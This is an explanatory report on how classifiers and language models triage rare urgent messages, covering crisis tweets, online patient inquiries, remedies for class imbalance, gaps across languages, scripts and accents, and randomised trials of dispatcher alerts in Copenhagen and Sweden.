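The datasets and label definitions differ, so a gap within one row is weak evidence of which method is better, and the order within each column is more informative. The trained classifier did badly on its two rarest categories, which had about 100 test posts each. GPT-4o did well on rare categories with a concrete subject and worse on broad ones, including the requests a rescue team would most want to see.

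Rarity doesn't explain all of the trained classifier's failures. It did worst on "response efforts", with an F1 of 0.32, even though that category had twice as many test posts as missing people. It labelled a third of the response posts "not humanitarian". Jiang and Radenkovic say overlapping meanings are a likely cause, since one short post can report damage, mention injured people and ask for help, but CrisisBench allows it only one label. Their test also included posts from the same disasters as the training data, so results in a new disaster could be worse.

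#### Patient messages

Triage categories for patient messages are ordered by urgency, so researchers can test directly for under-triage. In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, Zhou and Li (2026) used messages that patients had sent to an online medical service. Each belonged in one of four categories: self-care, a routine visit, review by a clinician within 24 to 48 hours, or emergency care. They used keywords to find more of the serious cases, but only 26 of the 300 test messages were emergencies.

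Researchers compared classifiers trained on 700 messages with six language models given written instructions and up to 12 worked examples. The trained classifiers included logistic regression (a simple statistical method) and BioBERT (a small neural model for medical text).

| Model | Macro-F1 | Emergencies recognised, of 26 | Emergencies ranked at least two levels too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioBERT | 0.38 | 7 | 8 |
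| Logistic regression, equal numbers from each category | 0.32 | 17 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 11 | 0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.44 | 15 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.40 | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.48 | 17 | 0 |

Claude Haiku 4.5, the best language model by macro-F1, recognised no more emergencies than a logistic regression did. But the language models ranked the emergencies they missed only one level too low, so a clinician would still have read those messages within two days, though that is far too long for a stroke. The logistic regression put seven emergencies among the routine visits or self-care cases.

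GPT-4o-mini had the lowest under-triage rate, 5.3% of all 300 messages. Even a rate that low is compatible with missing 10 of the 26 emergencies, or 38%. The model was better at separating serious messages from minor ones, placing 62 of the 63 messages that needed urgent review or emergency care in one of those two groups.

These figures are rough because they are based on only 26 emergencies. The 95% confidence interval for Haiku's recall of 65% runs from 46% to 85%. The labels are uncertain too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the messages first, then two researchers checked the test set and changed 114 of its 300 labels. No clinician took part in either step. The trained classifiers learned from 700 of Sonnet's uncorrected labels, which probably put them at a disadvantage.

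### Remedies and their costs

**Class weights** multiply the loss on examples from rare categories. Balancing the Incident Streams data would mean counting each rescue request about 1,150 times as much as any other tweet. On the CrisisBench development posts, weighting raised the macro-F1 of Jiang and Radenkovic's classifier from 0.61 to 0.64 and lowered its accuracy from 83.6% to 82.5%, which is about 100 more errors in 8,935 posts. Weights add no new examples, and they magnify the effect of any wrong labels.

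**Focal loss** reduces the influence of examples the model already gets right. It multiplies the ordinary loss by (1 − q)^γ, where q is again the probability given to the correct answer and γ is usually 2. Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99 on each of the 70,335 other tweets and 0.1 on each of the 61 rescue requests. With the ordinary loss, the other tweets contribute 707 to the total and the rescue requests 140. With focal loss, they contribute 0.07 and 114, so training concentrates on the rescue requests. It also concentrates on wrongly labelled tweets, because those look like hard examples. Focal loss distorts the model's probabilities too. Neither Jiang and Radenkovic nor Zhou and Li tested it.

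**Undersampling** removes examples of the common categories from the training data, sometimes discarding most of the data. Zhou and Li cut their 700 training messages to 364, with 91 in each category. The logistic regression's F1 rose from 0.07 to 0.30 on emergencies, but fell from 0.57 to 0.44 on self-care and from 0.44 to 0.31 on routine visits. BioBERT, which was more vulnerable to a smaller training set, got worse in every category, including emergencies.

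Undersampling also inflates the scores, as in the flood example. Suppose a developer keeps all the urgent examples and a random fraction β of the others. In the training data, the odds that an example is urgent are then 1/β times the true odds. To undo this, multiply the odds implied by the model's score s, which are s/(1 − s), by β, and convert the result back to a probability:

p = βs / (βs − s + 1)

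*Calibrating Probability with Undersampling for Unbalanced Classification* (Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and colleagues, 2015) analyses the bias that undersampling introduces and how to correct it. If training keeps 1% of the majority-class tweets (β = 0.01) and the model gives a tweet a score of 0.9, the corrected probability is p = 0.009 / (0.009 − 0.9 + 1) = 0.009 / 0.109, or about 8%. A responder who read the score as a probability would overestimate the true probability by a factor of about 11.

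Undersampling also implicitly sets how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. At a score of 0.5, the formula gives a corrected probability of β/(1 + β), which is about 1% in this example. A team that keeps 1% of the common examples and leaves the threshold at 50% is therefore acting as if a miss were 100 times as bad as a false alarm, whether or not anyone chose that ratio. The correction doesn't change the order of the scores, so a team that reads the top k messages doesn't need it.

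Some developers instead correct the scores by fitting a logistic curve to them, a method called Platt's scaling. *Using Platt’s Scaling for Calibration After Undersampling* describes predictions from undersampled data as severely biased and examines the method's limits.

Oversampling repeats the rare examples. Showing a model the same 61 rescue requests a thousand times has much the same effect on the loss as weighting them, and the model may memorise their wording. Synthetic examples are meant to add variety. Wang and Lillis first made altered copies of real tweets until every information type had at least 500 examples. In a second method, they used GPT-Neo, an early open language model, to write new tweets until every type had at least 1,000. With only about 60 real rescue requests, more than nine in ten of the examples in that category would then be artificial.

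Neither kind of synthetic example gave a consistent improvement. The model's F1 on actionable types was 0.24 without synthetic examples, 0.23 with altered copies and 0.22 with generated tweets. The model trained on generated tweets was also the most accurate entry in the 2021 competition, so a team that judged the remedy by accuracy would have adopted it. Wang and Lillis suggest that the generated tweets may have been noisy, or may have repeated what the model had already learned in its earlier training. Modern language models write better tweets than GPT-Neo, but the experiment by Ativo and colleagues suggests that using them to find and label real tweets is more promising.

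Lowering thresholds requires no retraining. Mittal and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each category with Youden's J (recall + specificity − 1), which weights recall and specificity equally. For rescue requests among the 70,396 labelled tweets, gaining a percentage point of recall means catching less than one more tweet, while losing a percentage point of specificity adds about 700 false alarms.

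With the new thresholds, the classifier flagged 80 Hurricane Ida tweets as search and rescue requests and 9,519 as requests for goods or services. It had previously flagged none of either. The 9,519 are 5% of all the Ida tweets, about 31 times the share of such requests among the labelled tweets, so most of them are probably false alarms. Mittal and colleagues read a selection and judged the predictions fairly accurate, but they gave no precision figure. Neither of the two search and rescue examples they printed asks for rescue. One is a television station's announcement about the search for a missing boy, and the other is a post asking people to add to a list.

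The number of tweets flagged as actionable rose from about 4,800 to 37,295. At the flood team's speed of 218 messages an hour, reading them would take 171 hours instead of 22.

Class weights, resampling and lower thresholds all mainly reduce misses by accepting more false alarms. They are useful because the default balance between the two is wrong for emergencies, but a model that confuses rescue requests with news reports about them will still do so. Fixing that takes more real examples and clearer labels, which require time from people who know what an urgent message looks like.

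### What language models change

A language model that works from written instructions doesn't have to be trained on a lopsided training set. Its general training has already taught it many ways people ask for help, which probably explains why GPT-4o scored 0.70 on missing or found people without any labelled examples. This is a large advantage in a new disaster, when nobody has had time to label tweets.

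Classifiers also have difficulty at the borders between categories. In Zhou and Li's test, no leading language model had an F1 above 0.34 on messages that needed a clinician's review within two days, the category between a routine visit and an emergency. When two language models agreed that a message belonged in that category, they were right only about a quarter of the time. Adding examples to the instructions helped on average, but not reliably. Llama 3.1's macro-F1 fell from 0.38 with no examples to 0.35 with four, then rose to 0.46 with twelve. Changing a service's instructions can therefore change which patients wait, even if the model is not retrained.

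When emergencies are rare, most alarms are still false. Haiku's scores imply that it flagged 35 messages as emergencies and was right about 17, a precision of 49%. But emergencies made up 8.7% of that test set. Suppose they make up 1% of an ordinary inbox and the model's recall and false alarm rate stay the same. Among 10,000 messages, it would then catch 65 of 100 emergencies and raise about 650 false alarms, a precision of 9%. Precision in a real inbox might be higher, because Zhou and Li's keyword search probably also selected ordinary messages that resemble emergencies.

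None of these experiments used the strongest language models available in late 2026, which may well do better. But a newer model is not necessarily better at applying a particular set of labels. Ativo and colleagues chose GPT-4o for their experiment because it consistently scored higher than the newer GPT-5.1. Where the human labels are inconsistent, a stronger model may also lose points for disagreeing with a wrong label, and a test with 26 emergencies is too small to show whether this happened.

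## Whose requests for help are misread

A classifier with 90% recall overall can catch a smaller share of the urgent messages from some groups. Suppose people send 50 urgent messages during a flood, 40 in the area's main language and 10 in another. If the classifier catches 38 of the 40 and 7 of the 10, its overall recall is 90%, but its recall is 95% for the main language and 70% for the other.

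The team gets through 40% of the flagged messages in the first hour, so it has a 38% chance (0.95 × 0.4) of reaching an urgent message in the main language in that time and a 28% chance of reaching one in the other language. Without the filter, the chance was 2.2% for both. The filter greatly improves both groups' chances but creates a gap of 10 percentage points between them.

The gap widens after that hour. When the team has read every flagged message, 2 of the 40 urgent main-language messages (5%) and 3 of the 10 others (30%) are still in the unflagged pile. If the team stops there, nobody reads them. If it goes on to read the unflagged pile, the average wait is about 2.4 hours for the main-language senders and 8.2 hours for the others. Without a classifier, the average wait is 23 hours for both groups.

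A group can also end up worse off than with no filter if recall on its messages is lower than the share of all messages that the classifier flags, which is 5.4% in the example. Recall that low is unlikely for a language the classifier handles badly, but quite possible for one it cannot process at all.

### Is the gap an acceptable trade?

The argument for accepting the inequality is that both groups are better off with the filter. Switching it off would restore equality by cutting the number of urgent messages reached in the first hour from 18 to 1, and 2 or 3 of the 17 no longer reached in that hour would come from the group the change was meant to protect.

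That argument compares the filter with reading at random, but a team has other options. The table is based on two further assumptions, that a fifth of the 10,000 routine messages are in the second language and that the classifier wrongly flags 5% of routine messages in each language. The rows on lower thresholds and highest scores are also based on the assumption that scores follow a bell curve, as in the earlier example.

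| What the team does for an hour | Chance of reaching an urgent message, main language | Chance, other language | Urgent messages reached, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads at random, no filter | 2.2% | 2.2% | 1 |
| Reads flagged messages at random | 38% | 28% | 18 |
| Lowers the threshold for the other language until recall is 95% | 20% | 20% | 10 |
| Keeps the flags, but reads more of the other language's | 36% | 36% | 18 |
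| Reads the highest scores first | 88% | 53% | 41 |

Equal recall across languages is a poor goal for the first hour. To catch 95% of the urgent messages in the second language, the classifier has to flag 30% of the routine ones, which adds 500 false alarms to the queue. Speakers of that language then have a 20% chance of being reached in that hour, down from 28%, so they are worse off too. The benefit comes only after the team has cleared the longer queue, when it has missed two or three urgent messages instead of five.

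Dividing the reading time differently reduces the number of requests read by much less. If the team reads about half of the flagged messages in the second language and 37% of those in the main language, a request for help in either language has a 36% chance of being read, and the expected total falls by only a quarter of a message. This needs staff who can read the second language, or a good translation.

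Reading the highest-scored messages first is the best policy for both groups, but it also produces the widest gap between them. A weaker classifier misses more urgent messages and gives them lower scores, so even those that pass the threshold are read later.

Another objection to the gap is that a classifier that is weak in one language puts the same people at the back of the queue in every flood, whereas with random reading anyone could face a delay. That is hard to justify when a small change in reading order would remove most of the difference. It is easier to justify on a first night when nobody on shift speaks the language.

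### People the data never contained

Recall covers only the messages the system collected, so it leaves out people who needed help but never sent one. Suppose 50 flood victims each post a request for rescue and the classifier flags 45 of them, a recall of 90%. If another 20 victims needed rescue but posted nothing, recall would still be 90%, but the team would have flags for only 45 of 70 people, or 64%. Even a perfect classifier would find only 50 of the 70.

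*Feeling Left Behind?* (2026) cites research finding that Twitter's users tend to be younger, richer, more educated and more urban than the general population, and that users whose posts carry a location are even more concentrated in cities and on coasts. *Beyond What Is Visible* (2026) reports an earlier study's finding that white users are over-represented in Twitter discussions of disasters and Black and Hispanic users are under-represented, by amounts that vary between regions.

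The 2010 earthquake in Haiti led to an argument about how much this matters. People could text their location and needs to a free number, 4636, and volunteers, most of them Haitian, translated about 80,000 messages. Some reports went onto a public map run with Ushahidi, a crisis-mapping platform. About 83% of men and 67% of women in Haiti had a mobile phone, so the service was less available to women from the start.

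Corbane, Lemoine and Kauffmann (2012), in *Relationship between the spatial distribution of SMS messages reporting needs*, compared 1,645 mapped reports from Port-au-Prince with 33,796 buildings that volunteers had marked as very heavily damaged or destroyed on aerial photographs. They found far more damaged buildings within a given distance of a typical report than they would expect if the two patterns were unrelated. They concluded that messages could be an early indicator of where the damage was.

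Ball, Klingner and Lum had already disputed this conclusion in *Crowdsourced data is not a substitute for real statistics* (2011), when the results first circulated. Places with many buildings tend to have both more messages and more damage. Once Lum accounted for the number of buildings, the messages barely improved predictions of damage, and the remaining relationship was weakly negative. A map of the city from before the earthquake would have been a better guide to the damage. Very few messages came from the Saint Antoine neighbourhood, east of the National Palace, although it was heavily damaged. Benetech's *Issues with Crowdsourced Data Part 2* (2011) describes several such zones.

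Damage is not the same as need, so this dispute can't fully settle where help was needed. Most of the messages asked for food, water or medical help, and people may have left the worst streets before they texted. The United States Institute of Peace (2010) found that responders used the reports to decide how, when and where to send resources. Ball and colleagues also thought the service was valuable for individual requests. They objected to treating the map as a picture of the whole city, on which districts that sent no messages look safe.

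### Who was reached after the 2023 earthquake in Türkiye

Two earthquakes struck Türkiye and Syria on 6 February 2023 and killed at least 53,537 people in Türkiye and 8,476 in Syria. *AI-Driven Disaster Response and Displacement Monitoring* (Al-Emadi, Imran and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Qatar Computing Research Institute worked with the United Nations Development Programme to turn tweets into maps of need. The maps left out Syria because little social media data came from there, so the system never had Syrian victims' messages to classify.

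Within a month, the system collected more than 94 million tweets by searching for words related to the earthquake. It then kept only the tweets that mentioned a specific place, such as a province or district, which left about 2 million, or 2%. The language model Mistral-NeMo sorted these into reports of missing people, requests or offers of shelter, and general requests for help. The resulting maps shaded each district by its level of need and marked districts with no reports.

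Most of the 92 million discarded tweets were presumably news, prayers and opinions. But a person under rubble may not write the name of the district, and pleas that didn't mention a place were discarded before they reached the language model. *A Guide to Using Social Media as a Geospatial Lens* (2026) describes the same limit in another project. The pattern of earthquake damage in tweets settled within about 12 to 14 hours, early enough to be useful, but only tweets tied to a place could contribute, and most posts have no precise coordinates.

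Al-Emadi and colleagues tested the sorting step on 500 tweets drawn at random from the 2 million. The table gives recall for two versions of the model's instructions and for a simple keyword search.

| Category | Keyword search | Long instructions | Short instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| General help requests | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| Missing people | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Shelter requests or offers | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

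The team used the short instructions, which still missed about half of the general help requests. If, hypothetically, half of these requests named a place, about a quarter of all general help requests would have appeared on the map. Longer instructions that described each category raised precision on help requests from 0.55 to 0.69 but halved recall, because the model missed requests that did not match the description. The measured figures are rough, since a random sample of 500 tweets probably contains few requests of each kind.

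It is less clear who got help. The maps helped UNDP and other responders assess needs, such as the number and location of shelter requests, but Al-Emadi and colleagues do not report how many people responders found because of the maps. They also give only one recall figure for all tweets. Many people in the affected provinces speak Kurdish or Arabic, and we cannot tell from that figure whether their requests were missed more often. Timing probably mattered too. According to Nextgov's *Twitter Cutoff in Turkey Amid Earthquake Rescue Operations* (2023), the monitoring service NetBlocks reported that Twitter was blocked in Turkey on 8 February, two days after the earthquakes, when rescuers were still pulling people out alive.

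After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, the American Red Cross gathered over two million posts and filtered them by keywords such as "shelter", and 31 volunteers answered 2,386 of them, according to *Examining hurricane–related social media topics longitudinally and at scale*. That is about one post in 840, so the choice of keywords did much to determine whom the volunteers could help.

### Languages and scripts

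Ticona and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, tested whether a language model rates the same emergency the same way in different languages. They collected 100 short descriptions of emergencies in English, used a translation model to translate them into 29 other languages, and asked Llama 3.2, a small open model, to rate each from not urgent to critical. Llama rated a major gas leak in a residential area critical in English and Indonesian, high in Spanish, medium in Chinese, low in Marathi and not urgent in Amharic. In 16 of the 30 languages, it gave no usable rating for more than a fifth of the scenarios.

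Human raters who saw the scenarios in English and in their own language mostly agreed with one another, but there were only two raters for each of four languages, and none for Marathi or Amharic. Some of the variation comes from the translations. The Chinese version, for example, reads more naturally as a leak of "atmosphere" than of gas. A person writing in Chinese would not make that mistake, so the test probably overstates the error for messages that people write themselves. The model was also among the smallest available and officially supports only eight languages.

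A service could instead translate every message into English first, but how well it handled each community's messages would then depend on the translation model. Ticona and Anastasopoulos scored translations of Covid-19 texts by their overlap with a human translation, where a score below 20 means that much of the information is lost. NLLB-200, a model built for less common languages, scored 6 when translating Dari into English, while Aya-101, a general multilingual model, scored 34. NLLB-200 did better on Nigerian Fulfulde, scoring 46 to Aya-101's 14.

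Stronger models show a much smaller gap on real messages. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) used 3,153 WhatsApp messages that pregnant women, mothers and carers had sent to a health organisation in India. About four in five Hindi messages and nearly three in four Telugu ones were in Latin letters. Averaged over four leading models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, recall on emergencies was 68% for English, 67% for Indian languages and Nepali in their own scripts, and 65% for the same languages in Latin letters. The models missed about a third of emergencies in every script, which is a bigger problem than the difference between scripts.

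The models made different mistakes when messages were written in Latin letters instead of the languages' own scripts. They more often answered that an emergency message contained too little information (19% against 12%) and less often called it a non-emergency (15% against 21%). They also raised false alarms on more of the non-emergencies (7% against 4%). Writers who use Latin letters may therefore do slightly better if a person promptly reads the messages marked "too little information", but they do worse if nobody reads them.

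Khullar and colleagues estimate that the script gap could cause nearly 2 million extra errors at this organisation. They applied an average loss of 8.6% to the 56% of its 41 million users who would write in Latin letters. The total covers every kind of error, including false alarms, so it is a poor estimate of missed emergencies.

Their remedy gives only the "too little information" messages a second pass, in which the model first rewrites them in the language's own script. On messages in Latin letters, this raised recall on emergencies from 64% to 69% for GPT-4o and from 64% to 72% for Qwen3, an open model. Rewriting every message first lowered GPT-4o's recall to 52%, perhaps because the rewriting or the longer reasoning lost details that the model had used.

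Some systems fail before they score a message. *LLMs in the Real World* (Court, Downing and Elsner, 2026) describes a visit to a 911 centre in Ohio that had introduced automatic translation of text messages in 55 languages. The software could handle Nepali only in the Devanagari script, but the area's Nepali speakers, most of whom belong to a Bhutanese-Nepali community, text almost exclusively in Latin letters. The only Arabic it could handle was Modern Standard Arabic, which people rarely use in text messages. Messages in non-Latin scripts went through only from phones on the AT&T network. The supplier had given the centre's staff no evaluation data, and senders were never told that a machine was translating.

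Court and colleagues object to comparing such a translation tool with no language help, because American law already requires emergency services to provide language help. The Ohio centre offers human interpreters on voice calls and used them on about 4,000 of 670,000 calls (0.6%) in 2024, although 6.4% of the area's residents speak English less than very well. Some of those residents manage in English or have a relative call for them, and others may not call at all, so translation could still help if it worked for the way people write.

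The way people write also changes as a crisis goes on. Alim, Tamim and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?*, collected about 200,000 Bangla comments from the 2024 uprising in Bangladesh and the floods that followed. Classifiers trained on earlier phases lost 19 to 28 points of F1 on later ones. Showing a classifier the post that a comment replied to added 7 to 11 points. The classifiers were trained to recognise positive or negative sentiment, so the loss may be larger or smaller for requests for help.

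### Accents and speech recognition

Software that scores calls often works from an automatic transcript. Researchers measure a transcript's accuracy by its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. *TRIDENT* (Galbraith, Sutherland and Morgan, 2025) cites an older test of five commercial systems by Koenecke and colleagues, in which the rate averaged 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. In a 20-word plea, that is about seven errors instead of four. One large model had an error rate of 89% on Jamaican Patois, while a smaller version trained on Patois recordings had a rate of 30%.

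Newer tests find large gaps for some groups and none for others. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) reports error rates of 0.007 for speakers of American English and 0.143 for Vietnamese speakers, though Hindi speakers did better than every other non-native group. In *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026), which measured errors in individual sounds, speakers labelled Latino and Asian had the highest rates, and men and women differed little. But in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026), several non-native groups did significantly better than average. Results vary with the recordings and the software, so a call centre can't infer its own error rates from a published average.

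Which words transcription software gets wrong matters as much as how many. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) found substantial errors in every automatic transcript it examined, often in proper nouns and pronouns. In an emergency call, those words may identify the street and the person who is hurt. The review *Voice Agents* (2026) reports that in medical conversations that mix two languages, software gets many of the crucial words wrong even when its overall error rate looks acceptable. It also notes that most evidence covers one characteristic at a time, such as age, accent or disability, which leaves little evidence about, for example, elderly callers with strong accents.

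Emergencies can make speech harder for software to recognise. A stroke can slur the caller's speech, and Galbraith and colleagues argue that stress pushes Caribbean speakers from standard English towards creole, the variety that software transcribes worst. They propose a system that would move a call up the queue when the transcript is unreliable and the voice sounds distressed, so that a person listens sooner.

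This would turn a cause of under-triage into a cause of over-triage. A caller with a strong accent and a minor problem might go ahead of a calm caller reporting a heart attack in standard English, although the system also checks the transcript for urgent content to guard against this. Detecting distress is also unreliable. Galbraith and colleagues cite a study in which emotion recognition was 63% accurate on a standard test set but only 46% accurate on real emergency calls. They haven't yet tested their own design on Caribbean emergency calls.

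A service that wants to check how well a classifier handles its calls from people with limited English will have trouble finding enough of them. *Comparison of Emergency Medical Dispatch Systems for Performance of Telecommunicator-Assisted Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* examined six months of cardiac arrest calls in Los Angeles. Of the 597 that met its criteria, only 61 came from callers with limited English. If a classifier recognised cardiac arrest in 43 of those 61 calls, its recall would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 58% to 80%. A service would need several years of calls, or data from several cities, to tell whether the gap in recall between these callers and others was serious or modest.

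### Dialect and moderation

A content moderation filter may mistake ordinary wording in a minority dialect for abuse and remove a request for help before a separate classifier for urgent posts can score it. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) cites several studies in which text by or about minority people was disproportionately flagged as harmful and filtered out of the data used to train language models. Models trained on the remaining text have less exposure to minority dialects.

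Newer measurements concern language models in general. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) studied reward models, which score a language model's answers during training to steer it towards what people prefer. These models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on texts in African American Language than on texts in mainstream English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that all six language models it tested were more likely to continue a text in standard English even when the user had written in African American English, and that grammar was the strongest trigger of this switch.

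A 4% loss of accuracy is modest, and choosing between two answers is a different task from spotting a threat or a plea. Neither result measures a moderation system's recall on requests for help in dialect. To measure that, a platform would need readers who know the dialect to label a sample of the posts its filters removed.

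## What dispatchers do with a machine's advice

When the software misjudges a call, it does less harm if a dispatcher notices and overrules it. Two randomised trials in ambulance dispatch measured how staff respond to a model's advice. In the Copenhagen trial, alerts did not measurably change how many cardiac arrests dispatchers recognised. In the Swedish trial, dispatchers usually followed the model and made somewhat better choices, though they would apparently have done better by following it every time.

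### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

The older trial, *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, ran from September 2018 to December 2019. Copenhagen's ambulance service received 226,130 emergency calls in those 16 months. The model analysed 169,049 of them. The rest came in while its undersized servers were down. According to the Danish cardiac arrest registry, 1,110 of the analysed calls (0.7%) were for cardiac arrests that no ambulance crew had witnessed.

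| | Model | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Specificity | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Precision | 17.8% | 55.8% |

The model missed about 167 cardiac arrests and the dispatchers missed about 250, but more than four out of five of the model's alerts were false.

The trial tested the alerts only on calls in which the model suspected a cardiac arrest. For each call, a computer decided at random whether the dispatcher saw a conspicuous alert or the system recorded the time without showing one. A dispatcher who saw an alert could ignore it or immediately send an ambulance and a second vehicle with a physician. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1%) with the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) without it, a difference that chance could easily explain (P = .15). The results are compatible with an effect anywhere from a loss of about 2 percentage points to a gain of about 7. Dispatchers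 in both groups took 1.7 minutes on average to recognise an arrest, although the alert appeared after 1.4 minutes.

The alerts could have raised recognition by at most 9.5 percentage points, because dispatchers already recognised 90.5% of the arrests the model caught. That is higher than the 77.5% they recognised overall, because the arrests the model catches usually sound like arrests to a dispatcher too. The researchers had chosen their sample size to detect a gain of 10 points, based on an earlier comparison of the model with dispatchers. In the two groups together, the model caught 54 arrests that dispatchers missed, about 5% of the 1,110 arrests.

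The main result also leaves out the false alerts. The computer assigned 5,242 calls to one group or the other, but the researchers analysed only 654, mainly because most of the others were not arrests. In the group that saw alerts, 2,122 of the 2,581 alerts were false. Excluding them makes sense when measuring the share of arrests recognised, but the main comparison therefore doesn't show how much attention they took up or how many ambulances dispatchers sent out needlessly because of them.

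The researchers separately estimated the effect of obeying every alert. Of the 4,283 false alerts in both groups, 2,764 came from calls that received a full cardiac arrest response anyway, presumably because many of the patients were gravely ill for another reason. Obeying the other 1,519 would have raised the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7%, or about 28 extra urgent responses for each of the 54 additional arrests recognized. By the rule for setting thresholds, obeying every alert is worthwhile if missing an arrest is more than 28 times as bad as sending an ambulance needlessly. That seems likely, unless the extra trips leave other urgent patients waiting.

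The researchers concluded that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts, and wished they had given the dispatchers more training. Doubting the alerts was reasonable, though, because an alert is usually wrong when little else in the call suggests an arrest. Dispatchers may also have learned from earlier alerts and done better on calls without one, which would hide some of the alerts' benefit.

Juul Grabmayr, Dicker and colleagues (2024), in *Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, reviewed 62 studies of how dispatchers recognise arrests and found no other randomised trial. They cite an earlier review in which dispatchers recognised 79% of arrests on average, ranging from 46% to 98%. The same alerts might add much more in a service near the bottom of that range than in Copenhagen.

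### Choosing the next patient in Sweden

The Swedish trial, called MADLAD, tested a tool that helps dispatchers choose which low-priority patient gets the next free ambulance. When a dispatcher pressed the button to compare patients, the system randomly either marked the patient with the highest risk score or stored the scores and showed nothing. Between February 2021 and December 2024, Spangler and colleagues recorded 1,245 such comparisons, 660 with the marking and 585 without, involving 2,764 patients.

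| Who chose | Sickest patient got the first ambulance |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 55.7% |
| Dispatcher alone | 62.5% |
| Dispatcher with the tool | 68.3% |
| Model, if dispatchers had always followed it (estimate) | 72.2% |

A random choice is right more than half the time because most situations involved two patients and ties counted as correct. Dispatchers working alone beat chance by about 7 points, and the tool nearly doubled that margin. The figures are modest because it is hard to rank patients by telephone when a nurse has already judged them all fairly stable.

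Dispatchers who saw the marking also decided faster. They sent the ambulance a median of 96 seconds after pressing the button, compared with 202 seconds for dispatchers who did not see it. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

The main result is fragile. The p-value was 0.047, just below the usual limit of 0.05. Some patients had no recorded vital signs, so the researchers filled the gaps with plausible values drawn at random. Spangler and colleagues found that changing the random seed, the number that starts those draws, could make the result significant or not. They also stopped before reaching the planned 1,500 situations because the study had to go into a doctoral thesis. The trial suggests an improvement of about 6 points, with a plausible range from almost nothing to about 11. A similar improvement in a secondary measure, which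 combined treatment, hospital admission and death, makes a real but modest benefit more likely.

The groups were also uneven. Before exclusions, the computer had assigned 969 situations to the tool and 876 to the control group, and Spangler and colleagues suspect that some dispatchers tried again when the screen showed no advice. The software put an identical repeat in the same group, but a dispatcher who added another patient could get a new random assignment. The researchers excluded 350 comparisons because no ambulance went out before the next comparison, and 200 of those were in the control group. The repeats suggest that some dispatchers wanted the advice, but they probably did little to bias the result, since patients in the two groups were similar in age and sex.

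### Why an override rate needs a baseline

Dispatchers who saw the model's choice marked sent the ambulance to that patient in 80.9% of situations. Dispatchers in the control group, who did not see the model's choice, picked the same patient in 54.0% of situations, so much of the agreement in the first group would have happened without the marking.

The effect of the advice is easier to see as a share of the real disagreements. Let b be the share of cases in which staff agree with the model without seeing its advice, and a the share in which they agree after seeing it. If nobody moves away from the model's choice on seeing it, the share of disagreements in which staff give way is:

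(a − b) / (1 − b)

In the Swedish trial, dispatchers switched to the machine's choice in about 58% of disagreements, calculated as (80.9 − 54.0) / (100 − 54.0). They kept their own choice in the other 42%, which is more than twice the override rate.

In Copenhagen, dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the arrests for which they saw an alert, so they overrode only about 7% of correct alerts, a lower rate than in Sweden. But they recognised 90.5% without the alert. By the same calculation, the alerts led them to recognise about 27% of the arrests they would otherwise have missed, and chance could account for all of that difference. The advice therefore changed less in Copenhagen than in Sweden, even though dispatchers overrode it less often.

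A service that shows its advice in every case can't calculate b. To do so, it could hide the advice in a random sample of cases, as both trials did, or ask staff to record their own choice before they see the advice. Recording a choice first takes time, and the delay matters more in a suspected cardiac arrest than in a choice between two stable patients.

Spangler and colleagues also found no significant change in compliance over the trial. The odds that a dispatcher followed the model fell by an estimated 2% a month, but the confidence interval just included no change. At that rate, the odds would halve in about three years, so the trial doesn't rule out a slow loss of trust.

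### Overridden alerts in hospitals

Hospital software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions has a much longer record than dispatch models. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) combined studies of alerts about drugs that interact badly. Clinicians overrode 79.8% of the alerts on average, with rates from 55.4% to 95.7% in individual studies. Between 3.2% and more than 90% of overrides were inappropriate, depending on the study. Only five of the 44 studies in the review examined what happened to patients.

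The usual explanation is alert fatigue: staff who see too many irrelevant alerts stop paying attention to any of them. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how repeated false alerts can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians also dismiss alerts that could prevent harm. Copenhagen's alerts carried the same risk, because only 17.8% of them were correct.

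However, staff may override alerts for reasons other than fatigue. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that an alert may be a duplicate, arrive at the wrong time or concern a known exception. The override rates in *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* support this. The paper covers 2,361 alerts about common painkillers such as ibuprofen, for patients whose genes make them break the drugs down slowly. Emergency staff overrode 4% of the alerts, family and internal medicine doctors 52%, and rheumatologists 57%.

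The patients' history probably explains much of that spread. Clinicians overrode 60% of alerts when the patient had used such a drug before and about 4% when the patient had not. A doctor who has seen a patient tolerate a drug has a reason to ignore the warning, but the override rate can't show whether that reason was good enough.

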